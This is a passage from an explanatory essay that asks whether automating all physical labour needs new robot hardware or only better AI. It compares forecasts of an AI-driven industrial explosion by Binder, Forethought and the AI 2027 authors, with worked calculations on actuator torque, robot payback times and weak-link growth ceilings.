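# Does automating all physical labour require a leap in robot hardware, or only better AI?

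## What does it mean to say that hardware, not AI, limits robots?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves under the control of a computer. Factories have used robot arms for about sixty years, mostly to repeat preprogrammed motions. People still do most of the work that involves handling varied objects in places not designed for robots. Whether better AI could enable robots to do that work depends on how well software can control a robot's body and on what that body can do.

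The question matters a great deal to forecasts of very fast economic growth, which start from artificial general intelligence (AGI). Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. His companion essay, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, requires only a system that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely. If such a system takes over the research that improves AI, its abilities may grow very quickly, which forecasters call an intelligence explosion. In an industrial explosion, the physical counterpart, machines would build more machines without human labour, and output would climb. The research group Forethought, in *The Industrial Explosion*, expects the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first.

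Jack Wiseman doubts that the robots would follow so readily. In his essay *And then we get the robots*, published in the online magazine Inference on 30 April 2025, he supposes that a superintelligent AI has already produced perfectly realistic simulations for training robots and found the best possible learning method for their current bodies. Even then, he argues, robots would do some useful work but far from everything people do, and getting close to all physical labour would take "a leap forward in hardware progress".

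In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that today's human-shaped robots lack the sense of touch on which human dexterity depends. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, disagrees, arguing that robot bodies have long been good enough for skilled work but have lacked a competent controller.

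### The argument, premise by premise

Wiseman does not set his case out formally, but it comes apart into four premises.

1. Forecasts of explosive growth need machines to do nearly all physical tasks.
2. The best possible software, running on the robot bodies that exist now, would leave a good part of those tasks undone.
3. Closing the gap takes new kinds of component, and these come out of research on physical materials and devices.
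4. No intelligence, however great, can finish that research by reasoning and simulation alone.

If all four hold, robots that do everything people do must wait for workshops and laboratories, whatever happens inside data centres.

The claim about what the forecasts need would be wrong if an economy could grow explosively while people still did some of the jobs, and Binder thinks it could. He reckons that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone who had done the other 19 could move to the remaining one.

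One way to test the claim about ideal software is teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot's movements from a distance. If an operator can do a task through an existing robot, the body is good enough for that task, and whatever stops the robot from doing it alone is software. A commenter on Wiseman's essay raised this objection, writing that people become fairly good at driving an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours, and that an AI that could not match them would hardly deserve to be called an intelligence explosion. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that today's hardware is very capable when a human brain controls it, and that people who blame the hardware are making excuses.

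An operator's failure at a task does not show that the robot's hardware is incapable of it. The operator may be struggling with a headset and hand controllers that give almost no sense of force, a handicap good software would not have. Binder therefore treats teleoperated demonstrations as a lower bound on what a robot's body can do. To refute Wiseman, the demonstrations would have to include the tasks in dispute, such as finding a connector by feel behind a panel, and not just undisputed ones such as folding laundry.

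The roboticists whom Quanta Magazine interviewed fall between Wiseman and Binder on whether robots need new kinds of components. Most expect progress to require hardware as well as software, and they want better touch sensors and hands that are both strong and compliant. None thought that robots would need artificial muscles instead of motors. Wiseman's examples of the inventions required, which he takes from a British government research programme, include both sensitive skins and artificial muscles, so the interviewees would accept roughly half his list. Binder would accept less of it, since he regards the remaining work as "engineering rather than new science". If someone built a robot from catalogue parts and it did the disputed tasks, that would settle the question in Binder's favour.

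That leaves the claim about thinking alone, which Wiseman identifies as the crux. He asks how good physics simulations can become, and whether hardware could ever be designed entirely inside a computer. An AI might choose the magnets for a robot's shoulder, but it would have to balance their strength against weight, durability and ease of manufacture. It might propose a layout for the sensors in an artificial skin, but someone would still have to find out how the skin held up after a month of hard use. The premise would be false if designs made in simulation worked the first time anyone built them, and kept working.

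Wiseman grants that very good AI would cut the number of rounds of building and testing. This weakens his argument, because the testing that remains could cause a delay of six months or thirty years, and he gives no estimate. Binder points out that building robots in bulk would take several years anyway, and that designs could improve during that time. The research might therefore be unavoidable but cause very little delay.

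### How a robot picks up a cup

All of this assumes a clear line between software and hardware, so we can follow one action through the whole robot. Suppose someone asks a household robot to pick up a paper cup of coffee.

The robot's cameras supply an image of the table, and small devices in its joints measure the angle of each one. Some robots also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensor readings go to the control policy, software that Brooks describes as a mapping from what the sensors deliver at this moment to what the robot should do at this moment. In most recent robots, the policy is a trained neural network. One family, vision-language-action models, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, takes in video and a spoken or written request and puts out movement commands. According to Quanta Magazine, these models mostly learn to move between positions, meaning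 where the hand is and how far the fingers are closed.

The commands then become electric current in the actuators, the parts that produce movement. In most robots an actuator is an electric motor with a gearbox, and the gearbox is there because motors spin fast and push weakly. Roboticists call it a reducer. It trades the motor's speed for turning force, or torque, according to two simple relations:

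joint torque = gear ratio × efficiency × motor torque

joint speed = motor speed ÷ gear ratio

To take an example with round numbers, a full cup weighing 0.4 kg at the end of an arm stretched out 0.6 m needs about 2.4 newton-metres of torque at the shoulder (0.4 × 9.8 × 0.6). Holding up the arm itself takes another 8.8 if it weighs 3 kg, with its weight centred halfway along. A motor that supplies 0.15 newton-metres is far too weak to provide the total of 11.2 directly, but through a reducer with a ratio of 100 and an efficiency of 80% it delivers 12, at a hundredth of its original speed. Nearly four-fifths of the torque is needed just to hold up the arm, and a heavy motor at the wrist would add to that load. This is why engineers care about torque density, the torque an actuator delivers per kilogram of its own mass.

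The robot then has to grip the object with its end effector, the tool at the end of its arm. Brooks writes that this is still most often a pair of parallel fingers that move together and apart, a design from the mid-1960s. Suction cups are also common and work well on parcels. To hold a paper cup, the fingers must press hard enough to stop it slipping but gently enough not to crush it, so the robot has to control force as well as position. Engineers have known for more than forty years how to do this for a specific job. They program the arm to behave as if it contained a spring and a shock absorber, and make the imaginary spring soft in the direction of contact. The robot also has to measure how hard it is pressing, which it can do with force sensors in its joints or a type of motor whose current indicates the force fairly accurately. It usually cannot detect the tiny vibration at the fingertips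 that warns a person that a cup is slipping before it has visibly moved.

All of a robot's hardware needs power. The Financial Times opinion column *AI does not mean the robots are coming* notes that factory arms plug into the mains and so cannot move around. A household robot carries a battery, and a larger battery lets it work longer but adds weight for the motors to move.

If the cup falls, any of these parts may be at fault. The policy may have got the cup's position wrong, or the motors may have reacted too slowly. It may also be that nothing in the hand measured the slip, in which case no policy could have reacted until the cameras showed the cup moving.

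Hardware and software also shape each other's development, so present-day robots are poor evidence for either camp. Sangbae Kim of MIT, who developed the force-reading motors, told Quanta Magazine that researchers had tried to teach robots by trial and error long before it worked. Robots with conventional motors broke whenever they made a mistake. His motors could absorb the shocks, and robots that learned to walk well followed. Hardware held back software in that case. Binder describes the reverse, in which nobody had much reason to build a capable general-purpose body while no software could use it. A contributor to an online forum thread, *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, adds that bad control makes hardware more expensive, because a clumsy robot needs better sensors and softer grippers to protect things from its errors, while a robot with perfect software might get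 by with cheap parts.

### Three things people mean by a hardware bottleneck

People in the same forum thread talk past each other about what limits robots. One contributor blames robot bodies that are fragile and slow. Another blames return on investment, since people remain cheaper than robots for many jobs. When told that this sounds like a hardware bottleneck after all, he half agrees. The term "hardware bottleneck" covers at least three different complaints, and better AI would affect each of them differently.

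The strongest complaint about hardware is that no known design can do the task. Brooks makes this complaint about touch. He thinks that fiddly jobs, such as taking a match from a box and lighting it, will require a level of touch sensing that nobody has yet built, even in a laboratory. Only this complaint, if correct, calls for a hardware leap, meaning a new kind of component that does what refining existing parts cannot.

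Often, though, a design exists but is too fragile, too slow or too expensive to be worth using. Brooks notes that many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but nobody has made the fingers strong, robust and long-lived enough for real industrial work. The research organisation Epoch AI says robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but that working 20 hours a day makes up for some of the difference. In a 20-hour day, a robot at a third of human speed does about five-sixths of the work a person does in an eight-hour shift, and a robot at a tenth of human speed does a quarter.

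Costs also depend on how fast a robot works and how long it lasts. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, assuming it works as fast as the worker. At a tenth of the speed, it would take sixty weeks, not counting repairs, and a robot whose fingers wear out after six months would never pay for itself. Better control could make the robot faster without changing its body, but it could do little about wear beyond moving the robot more gently.

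The third complaint is that there are too few robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It also finds that the supply of high-precision reducers currently limits output to roughly 500,000 a year, though it expects that limit to rise as suppliers respond. Even with flawless software and designs, people would still do most physical work for some years because there would not be enough robots. Making enough would take factories and time, but no new invention. Binder rightly separates this delay from the delay of not knowing what to build, since evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, a shortage of reducers does not show that robots cannot wire a building. A video of a robot wiring one would show that it can do the task, but not that it would survive a year of doing it.

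### All physical labour, or the labour that growth needs

"All physical labour" is also ambiguous. Wiseman sets the bar at 100% of human tasks, the level he thinks the forecasts require. This includes cutting hair and helping a frail person out of bed. Binder considers only the tasks needed for an economy that puts its output into building more machines. Such an economy needs enormous amounts of construction, machining and electrical equipment, but it could leave the work of waiters, babysitters and care workers unautomated. Even within this smaller set, he guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few percent of the tasks, especially work by feel in places the worker cannot see, routing cables and other floppy things, and the most dexterous handling.

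Wiseman and Binder contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Wiseman accepts that better software would let robots do some useful work, and Binder accepts that some work would still be hard to automate. Automating every physical task could require a hardware leap even if an industrial explosion does not. They disagree about how much work would be left for people, and whether growth could continue while people do it.

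Brooks applies yet another standard, which is whether a humanoid robot can take over a person's job with nothing about the job changed. Many makers of humanoid robots promise this, and he calls it fantasy to expect it within decades. Yet he also expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots with wheels and with grippers or suction cups, doing many specialised jobs, and his own company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. Binder, unlike the humanoid makers, would change the job, by bolting the tool directly to the robot's arm and redesigning the workplace around it. Brooks's evidence is therefore strong against humanoids as drop-in workers, but much weaker against automating a factory designed for machines from the start. It is most relevant to Binder's plan for repairs in older plants, where the equipment suits human hands and Binder too is counting on somewhat human-shaped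 robots.

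## What do forecasts of explosive growth assume about robots?

Every factory needs workers, and workers can't be manufactured, so adding factories and tools to a fixed labour force brings smaller and smaller gains. Robots that did all the work would remove that limit. Aschenbrenner (2024) illustrates this in *Situational Awareness*, an essay on superintelligence, with the computer game Factorio, in which a player's factories supply more factories until they cover the planet. He expects growth of 30% a year or more, which would double output in under three years, compared with roughly twenty for the world economy now.

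Binder and Forethought reason in the same way, as do Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of AI development over the next few years. But they disagree with one another about where capable robots would come from, and give very different amounts of evidence.

### Are today's robot bodies nearly good enough?

Aschenbrenner spends about a page on robots. He used to think that slow progress in robotics would hold back AI's effect on the physical world, but he now calls robotics mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms and writes that robot hardware is "well on its way to being solved". He names no robot, test or component in support. Language models could learn from the whole internet, he argues, but robots have no similar store of actions to learn from, so researchers must rely on simulation, trial and error, and models trained on other data. He thinks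 hundreds of millions of AI researchers would work out how to train robots this way. They might, but a robot can also lack a sense of touch, and his argument deals only with training data.

Aschenbrenner allows a few years for solving the learning problems, testing in the physical world and building the first robots by ordinary means. Wiseman agrees that the testing is slow. He writes that researchers can check entirely on a computer whether an automated AI researcher has improved, but that a better robot algorithm needs expensive trials in the real world. Aschenbrenner allows no time for inventing a missing component, because he does not think one is missing.

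Yet he also expects far better robots than today's. He imagines superintelligent scientists compressing a century of research into years, helped by robot technicians that move at least ten times as fast as humans. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of current robot speeds, that would be a 30- to 100-fold improvement. Better software could provide part of this speedup, but moving an arm along the same path in a tenth of the time requires a hundred times the acceleration, which software can't produce if the motors lack the torque.

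Binder also points out that industrial arms have been more precise and forceful than human arms for over fifty years, and that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a split hook, a pair of rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch, and he thinks robot hands are already better than that. The hook is good evidence that some manual work doesn't need touch-sensitive skin, but it is less convincing for the fiddliest work, because most wearers also have a natural hand and can feel the cable pull as they use the hook.

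Forethought treats the human body as proof that machines could match it. Evolution is a blind search, so it would be surprising if human bodies had reached the limits of what physics allows, and some animals and specialised robots already outperform people at particular tasks. This is a good reason to think that a robot that can do all physical labour is possible. But it doesn't show when one could be built, and Wiseman thinks robots need better versions of muscle and skin.

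Forethought uses prices to gauge the pace of progress, though a robot can halve in price without its hands getting any better. Goldman Sachs estimated that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, after earlier forecasting falls of 15 to 20%. Forethought guesses that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years.

### Robots that a superintelligence designs

In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AI arrives before the robots and designs them. The United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI directs the conversion of existing factories to robot production. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine this conversion going about five times as fast as the shift to war production in the Second World War. Human workers take instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. At that rate, annual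 output would be about 18 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2025 production, counting robot arms, humanoids and four-legged robots.

Many of the new machines would stay in one place. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest metal 3D printers that are orders of magnitude more precise than today's, and new chemical processes for extracting materials from ore. The AIs they describe still need real-world experiments to develop all this, but far fewer than human roboticists would, because the simulations are excellent and companies such as Tesla have built large fleets of robots by 2027 that supply data.

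The schedule depends on how many fewer experiments the AIs need, but the evidence Kokotajlo and Lifland give for speed is mostly about logistics. They say a superintelligence could tell each worker which piece to install where, while keeping track of every supplier. They also cite, "with a massive grain of salt", a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time. Even if Huang is right, the data centre was built from parts that people already knew how to make, so its construction time is a poor guide to how long it would take to develop a durable artificial skin.

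The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates back. Its *AI 2040*, published in 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the plan as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. The extra ten years would give ordinary research a chance to produce components that a superintelligence has to invent within months in the earlier scenario.

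### Forethought's stages and its first doubling

Forethought describes an industrial explosion in stages that require different hardware. At first, AI directs human workers, which requires phones and cameras but no new robots. Robots and other machines then replace the workers, until a network of factories can make all its own parts and so copy itself, though no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Many of the early machines may be humanoid because existing equipment is designed for people, but machines that don't have to fit into human workplaces would be more efficient.

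The last stage is nanotechnology, in which machines build things on an atomic scale. Forethought expects this stage because small things are quicker to build, and cites bacteria, which multiply faster than larger organisms. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill call the robot stage "autonomous replicators" and discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

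The dispute over robot bodies is about the stage in which robots replace workers. Forethought tentatively estimates that, with current physical technology and abundant AI labour, the number of robots would double in about a year at the start of that stage. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought's research note, which it describes as rough, supports the one-year estimate with two calculations.

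One estimate compares US manufacturing's annual output with the capital it uses. Forethought gives these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, but it must mean trillions. Tesla's Shanghai factory alone makes 750,000 cars a year, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, and even at $20,000 each those would be worth $15 billion. The error doesn't affect the estimate, which depends only on the ratio. Capital is about 2.1 times annual output, so the sector takes about two years to produce goods worth as much as its capital. That is consistent with a doubling time on the order of a year, though it assumes that all manufacturing output, including bread and medicines, could be used as capital such as machine tools.

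The other calculation starts from a worker who earns $40,000 a year and a $100,000 robot that does the work of six such people:

yearly value of the robot's work = 6 × $40,000 = $240,000

payback time = $100,000 ÷ $240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months

If all that value went into more robots, their number would double every five months. But building robots also requires factories, so Forethought lengthens the estimate. For example, if each new robot needed another $140,000 of buildings and equipment, the payback time would rise from five months to a year.

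Forethought gives reasons why the real doubling time might be even shorter. People would help to build the robots, and existing factories could switch to making them. Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years when demand was high. Forethought's estimates are inconsistent, though. In the main text it gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but in the appendix it settles on "a few years" and then uses one year in the next calculation.

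A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes robots that can do every physical task and are built with current physical technology. If Wiseman is right, nobody can build such a robot, so the five-month payback time is for a machine that does not exist.

Forethought expects growth to speed up after the first doubling, as manufacturers gain experience and robots become cheaper. Judging by other industries, it guesses the robot stock must double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the first three would take three years in total, the next three 18 months, and the three after that nine months.

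Forethought argues that doubling times could eventually fall to days, citing fruit flies, which have brains and whose populations can double that fast. It concedes that factories or infrastructure might get cheaper more slowly than robots do, and so slow overall growth.

### How quickly could a whole economy copy itself?

Kokotajlo and Lifland also arrive at about a year, partly by comparing a car factory's weight with its output. They estimate the weight of Tesla's Shanghai plant from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons. At the same weight per square foot, the plant would weigh about 590,000 tons, though they think it is probably lighter. It makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in about five months.

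However, the plant makes cars rather than more car plants, and it depends on suppliers of steel, glass and chips whose own plants would also need copying. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a young robot economy to avoid some of this copying for a while by buying from the human economy and cannibalising its equipment. That would make its early doublings faster, but the advantage would shrink as the robot economy outgrew what people could supply.

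Binder includes suppliers in his calculation by using input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945, Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other and what equipment and buildings each one holds. Binder takes the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and assumes that robots and computer chips do the work of the labour force. He then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it put its output into expansion.

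The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find that maximum rate. An imaginary economy with only two goods, robots and steel, illustrates the idea. In a year, one robot can either assemble two new robots, using a tonne of steel for each, or make four tonnes of steel. The economy starts with 100 robots and 100 tonnes of steel. If 50 robots do assembly, they use all the steel and build 100 more robots, while the other 50 make 200 tonnes. After a year there are 200 robots and 200 tonnes of steel, and the economy can repeat the process at twice the scale.

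Other ways of dividing the work do worse. With 60 robots on assembly, there is still only enough steel for 100 new ones, and the 40 steelmakers produce just 160 tonnes, which is too little for the following year. With 40 on assembly, steel piles up but only 80 new robots appear. Whichever good grows most slowly soon holds back the other, so von Neumann's method looks for the plan in which the slowest one grows fastest:

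maximum growth factor = highest achievable value of the smallest ratio (stock at year's end ÷ stock at year's start)

Here the factor is 2. If the owners consumed half of each year's growth, it would fall to 1.5, and doubling would take ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5 = 1.7 years, or about 20 months. Binder gives the same figure for an automated economy that reinvests half its output.

Binder analyses 402 industries and finds that output could double roughly every year. Doubling still takes well under two years when he allows for construction time, and closer to two if the economy gives up fossil fuels. Much of the difference from today's growth comes from reinvesting more output. People now consume about four-fifths of it, because extra factories would have no workers.

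These rates apply to an economy that is already automated and has the right mix of machinery. For the transition from today's economy, Binder uses a simpler model with 71 sectors, in which overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two.

Binder calls his estimate conservative because it keeps 2017 production methods, which suit human workers and which a robot economy would redesign. He has a point about efficiency, but the tables don't show whether robots could do the work. They record what an industry pays for labour but not which physical tasks its workers do. When Binder replaces an electrician with a robot, he assumes a robot can do the electrician's job. He argues for this elsewhere in the essay, but the growth rate is not evidence for it.

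Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not change the model's growth rate much, because they are a small fraction of total output. Most of what an automated economy has to copy is other machinery, buildings and power plants. Robots that wore out ten times as fast would presumably also have little effect, since replacing them would cost roughly the same as a tenfold price increase. This is a strong reply to the objection that robots are too expensive or too fragile, but it does not help if no robot can do the job.

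### The six-week payback

The same point explains how Binder's economy can take a year to double even though he thinks a robot could pay for itself in six weeks, since the payback time counts only the price of the robot. His arithmetic is right. Round-the-clock work at $30 an hour is worth $5,040 a week, about a sixth of the robot's $30,000 price. Over a year the work would be worth about $263,000, close to the $240,000 in Forethought's calculation. Forethought's payback time is longer almost entirely because its robot costs more than three times as much.

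Binder's figure leaves out repairs, the slowness of present robots, electricity, installation and the computing that runs the AI. It also assumes there is enough work to fill all 168 hours of the week. A robot that worked 20 hours a day at a third of human speed would do $1,400 worth of work a week and need 21 weeks to pay for itself. One that worked at full speed in a workshop open 40 hours a week would need 25 weeks. The $30 hourly wage might also fall once millions of robots were competing for the same work.

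Most businesses would still be happy to recover a machine's cost in six months, so Binder's argument still holds if robots are slow and sit idle for some hours. Gaps in the robots' abilities could weaken it more. If a robot can wire most of a building but an electrician has to stay on site for the rest, the owner may save little of the electrician's wage. How much such gaps would slow the whole economy depends on how many people are free to do the remaining work.

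| Forecast | Assumption about robot hardware | Support for it | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Ordinary engineering at first, then invention by superintelligent AI | Asserts that hardware is nearly solved; argues only about training data | 30% a year or more, possibly several doublings a year |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Invention by superintelligent AI | Expects good simulations and large robot fleets to reduce physical testing | Doubling in about a year, or less with trade |
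| Forethought | No new technology for the first doubling, though robots can do every task; invention later | Human bodies as proof of what is possible | First doubling in about a year, or "a few years" |
| Binder | No new technology in the growth model; ordinary engineering for the hardest tasks | Industrial arms, remote manipulators and split-hook prostheses | Doubling in about a year, or under two with construction time |

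## Do those forecasts need every physical task to be automated?

In his Inference essay, Wiseman thinks the forecasts would require robots to perform "100% of human tasks", so any lasting gap in what robots can do would make the forecasts wrong. Simple arithmetic can test this claim. Whether it holds depends on how much work remains for people once machines do the rest, and on whether the people who lose their old jobs move into that work.

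### When every product needs a fixed mix of tasks

Imagine a building industry with 100 workers, of whom 5 wire houses and 95 do everything else. Every house needs the same amount of wiring. Robots then take over everything except the wiring. If the other 95 workers stop working, the 5 electricians can wire only as many houses as before, so output doesn't rise, however many robots there are. If all 95 become electricians, the industry can build 20 times as many houses.

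Wiring is the residual task here, the work people must still do after machines have taken over everything else. Let r be the share of today's labour that goes into residual tasks. If all workers move to those tasks:

greatest possible rise in output = 1 ÷ r

Output can rise 3-fold if the tasks left to people take up a third of today's labour, 20-fold if they take up 5%, and 100-fold if they take up 1%. When Binder allows for 20-fold growth with one task in 20 left to people, he assumes that all workers move into the remaining tasks.

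### When tasks can partly replace one another

Builders who were short of electricians would probably change how they built. They might buy wall panels with the cables already inside, which need more work in a factory and less on site. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, here called s. Suppose the price of an electrician's work doubles relative to a robot's. If s is 0, builders keep using the two in the same proportions. If s is 0.5, the ratio of robot work to electricians' work rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 41%. As long as s is below 1, every task remains essential, because builders still need someone to connect the panels, however many they buy.

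The standard formula for combining tasks is easiest to follow when s is 0.5. Let x be the amount of work that goes into a task, counting today's amount as 1. Then

labour services = 1 ÷ (average of 1/x over all tasks)

Labour services are all the work that people do, plus the work machines do in their place. Today every x is 1, so labour services are also 1. If machines do 95% of the tasks in practically unlimited amounts, 1/x falls to zero for those tasks, and the average of 1/x over all tasks drops to 0.05. Labour services then rise to 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, before any worker changes jobs. If all the workers then move to the remaining 5% of tasks, x for those tasks rises to 20. The average falls to 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, and labour services reach 1 ÷ 0.0025 = 400.

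For other values of s, the formula uses x^(−k) instead of 1/x, where k = (1 − s) ÷ s, and raises the average to the power −1/k at the end. If workers stay where they are, the average is simply r, which gives

ceiling if workers stay = r^(−1/k) = r^(−s/(1 − s))

If they move, each residual task gets 1/r times as much labour, so labour services grow by a further factor of 1/r:

ceiling if workers move = r^(−s/(1 − s)) × 1/r = r^(−1/(1 − s))

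| Share of labour in residual tasks | Workers | s = 0 (fixed mix) | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | stay | 1 | 1.6 | 3 |
| One third | move | 3 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 5% | stay | 1 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 5% | move | 20 | 72 | 400 |
| 1% | stay | 1 | 7.2 | 100 |
| 1% | move | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the same ceiling for workers who move. They also warn against taking "unlimited" machine work literally. If AI supplied at most nine times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise about tenfold at most, even with every task automated.

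The ceilings also apply only to labour services, but an economy needs buildings, machines and materials too. Suppose labour services account for two-thirds of costs and capital for one-third, again with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. Twenty times the labour with the same capital would multiply output by 1 ÷ (1/3 + 2/3 ÷ 20), or only about 2.7. For output to grow 20-fold, capital and the supply of materials would have to grow 20-fold too. Binder's model includes this growth in capital, and he expects minerals to last even if the economy becomes many times bigger. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so it could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil is the one resource he expects to run short, once the economy has grown severalfold.

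### The economics of weak links

Economists call a task that holds back everything else a weak link. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. The idea goes back to William Baumol's 1967 observation, now known as Baumol's cost disease, that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, and spending shifts towards work that is hard to speed up.

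*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, combines the cost disease with a model of automation. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth stays steady instead of exploding, and workers still earn about two-thirds of income even when machines do almost everything, because the few tasks left to humans are essential and expensive.

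Computers offer some evidence that weak links matter. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. In a paper with Christopher Tonetti, he finds that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%, while computing power rose sharply. An elasticity below 1 would produce that pattern, because the price of computing would fall faster than its use grew.

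Estimating s is harder because most studies measure how easily capital can replace labour, which is not quite the same thing. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a review of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and two newer studies with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for s, because the measured figure also includes firms' ability to automate more tasks, and they settle on 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. They think only an elasticity below about a third would prevent massive increases in output, and they doubt the true figure is that low. But even at a third, their own formula gives a 32-fold rise in output when 10% of tasks remain, if workers move.

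The elasticity matters much more if workers don't move to other jobs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making the cognitive half of all paid labour infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 18%. That is roughly the world Wiseman fears, with brilliant AI but no capable robots. However, the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, so it leaves the former office workers idle. Moving them to physical work would double the labour available for it, at least as measured by today's wages.

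Binder's "one task in 20" also differs from the 5% that Jones and Tonetti use to illustrate tasks that people will always do. They count all tasks, including those that machines took over long ago, and estimate that machines already do 81% of the tasks in American private business. This estimate is rough because they got it by asking ChatGPT to list and date the tasks. If 5% of all tasks can never be automated, that is about a quarter of the 19% that people still do, and with a fixed mix of tasks the ceiling is 3.8-fold rather than 20-fold. Anyone who claims that robots could do 95% of physical work should say whether they mean 95% of the work people do today or 95% of all physical work, including the digging that excavators already do.

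Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues much as it has since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060. But if people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

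Weak links only partly explain this slow start. The simulations also base the speed of automation on its pace in past decades, whereas the forecasters expect AGI to automate most work within a few years. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes this objection and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, largely because of earlier automation. An error in Jones and Tonetti's timetable would not refute their theory of bottlenecks.

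### Human workers directed by AI

Forethought expects AI to increase physical output about tenfold before capable robots arrive, just by telling people what to do. It attributes the gain to three sources.

Workers could become about twice as productive. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within single firms suggest that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. An AI watching through a phone camera could advise each worker in real time and bring most of them close to the best. Better planning and organisation could triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average. People whose office jobs had gone to AI could also take up manual work, which Forethought thinks could easily double output again. Together, these three gains would multiply output by 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10.

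The factors probably overlap. Top firms may be productive partly because they hire the best workers, and they may also own better machines, which advice can't supply. The last factor, the movement of workers, is already part of Binder's 20-fold growth, so multiplying his 20 by Forethought's 10 would count it twice. Without that factor, better direction might raise Binder's ceiling by up to six times.

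Even so, the tenfold estimate poses a difficulty for Wiseman's argument, because this stage needs no advance in robot hardware. At 30% a year, output would take almost nine years to grow tenfold. Even if the gain were only half what Forethought estimates, output could grow at that rate for about six years while robots were still poor at most jobs.

### Would the workers move?

In the building industry, if half of the 95 displaced workers became electricians, output could rise 10.5-fold instead of 20-fold. If only one in ten did, it could rise only 2.9-fold. Many people could not take up heavy or skilled manual work because of their age or health, and others would refuse.

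In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the analyst Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how many people an AI-run economy would need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough, wearing head cameras and taking instructions from AI through earpieces. Lee agrees that such an arrangement could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people and doubts that they would put up with it.

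Good pay might persuade many people to do the physical work that remains. In Aghion and colleagues' model, wages stay high because the remaining human work is valuable. Binder expects more people to take factory jobs during the early boom, when physical goods would be scarce and making them would pay well.

Training could be a bigger obstacle than pay. An AI can tell a new electrician through an earpiece which cable goes where, but it can't give them manual skill. Lee also notes that much of the knowledge in Taiwan's chip factories exists only in the heads of people who know how to adjust a particular machine. Cotra replies that AI systems would have learned much of this by then, or could work it out by trial and error. That might give workers the knowledge they need, but they would still have to practise the physical work.

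Lee's strongest objection is that the work left to people would be scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Work on telephone poles and in crawl spaces is also spread out. If each machine needed three minutes of human work for every hour it ran, one worker could look after 20 machines on a factory floor. If the machines were 27 minutes' travel apart, each visit would take half an hour, and the worker could look after only two. Remote-controlled robots would not help with tasks that no robot body can do.

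This makes Binder's 20-fold figure much more believable for large new factories than for repairs to scattered equipment. An economy building mainly for machines could put its plants close together, though it would have less choice about where to put mines and power lines.

### How long the ceiling leaves room for growth

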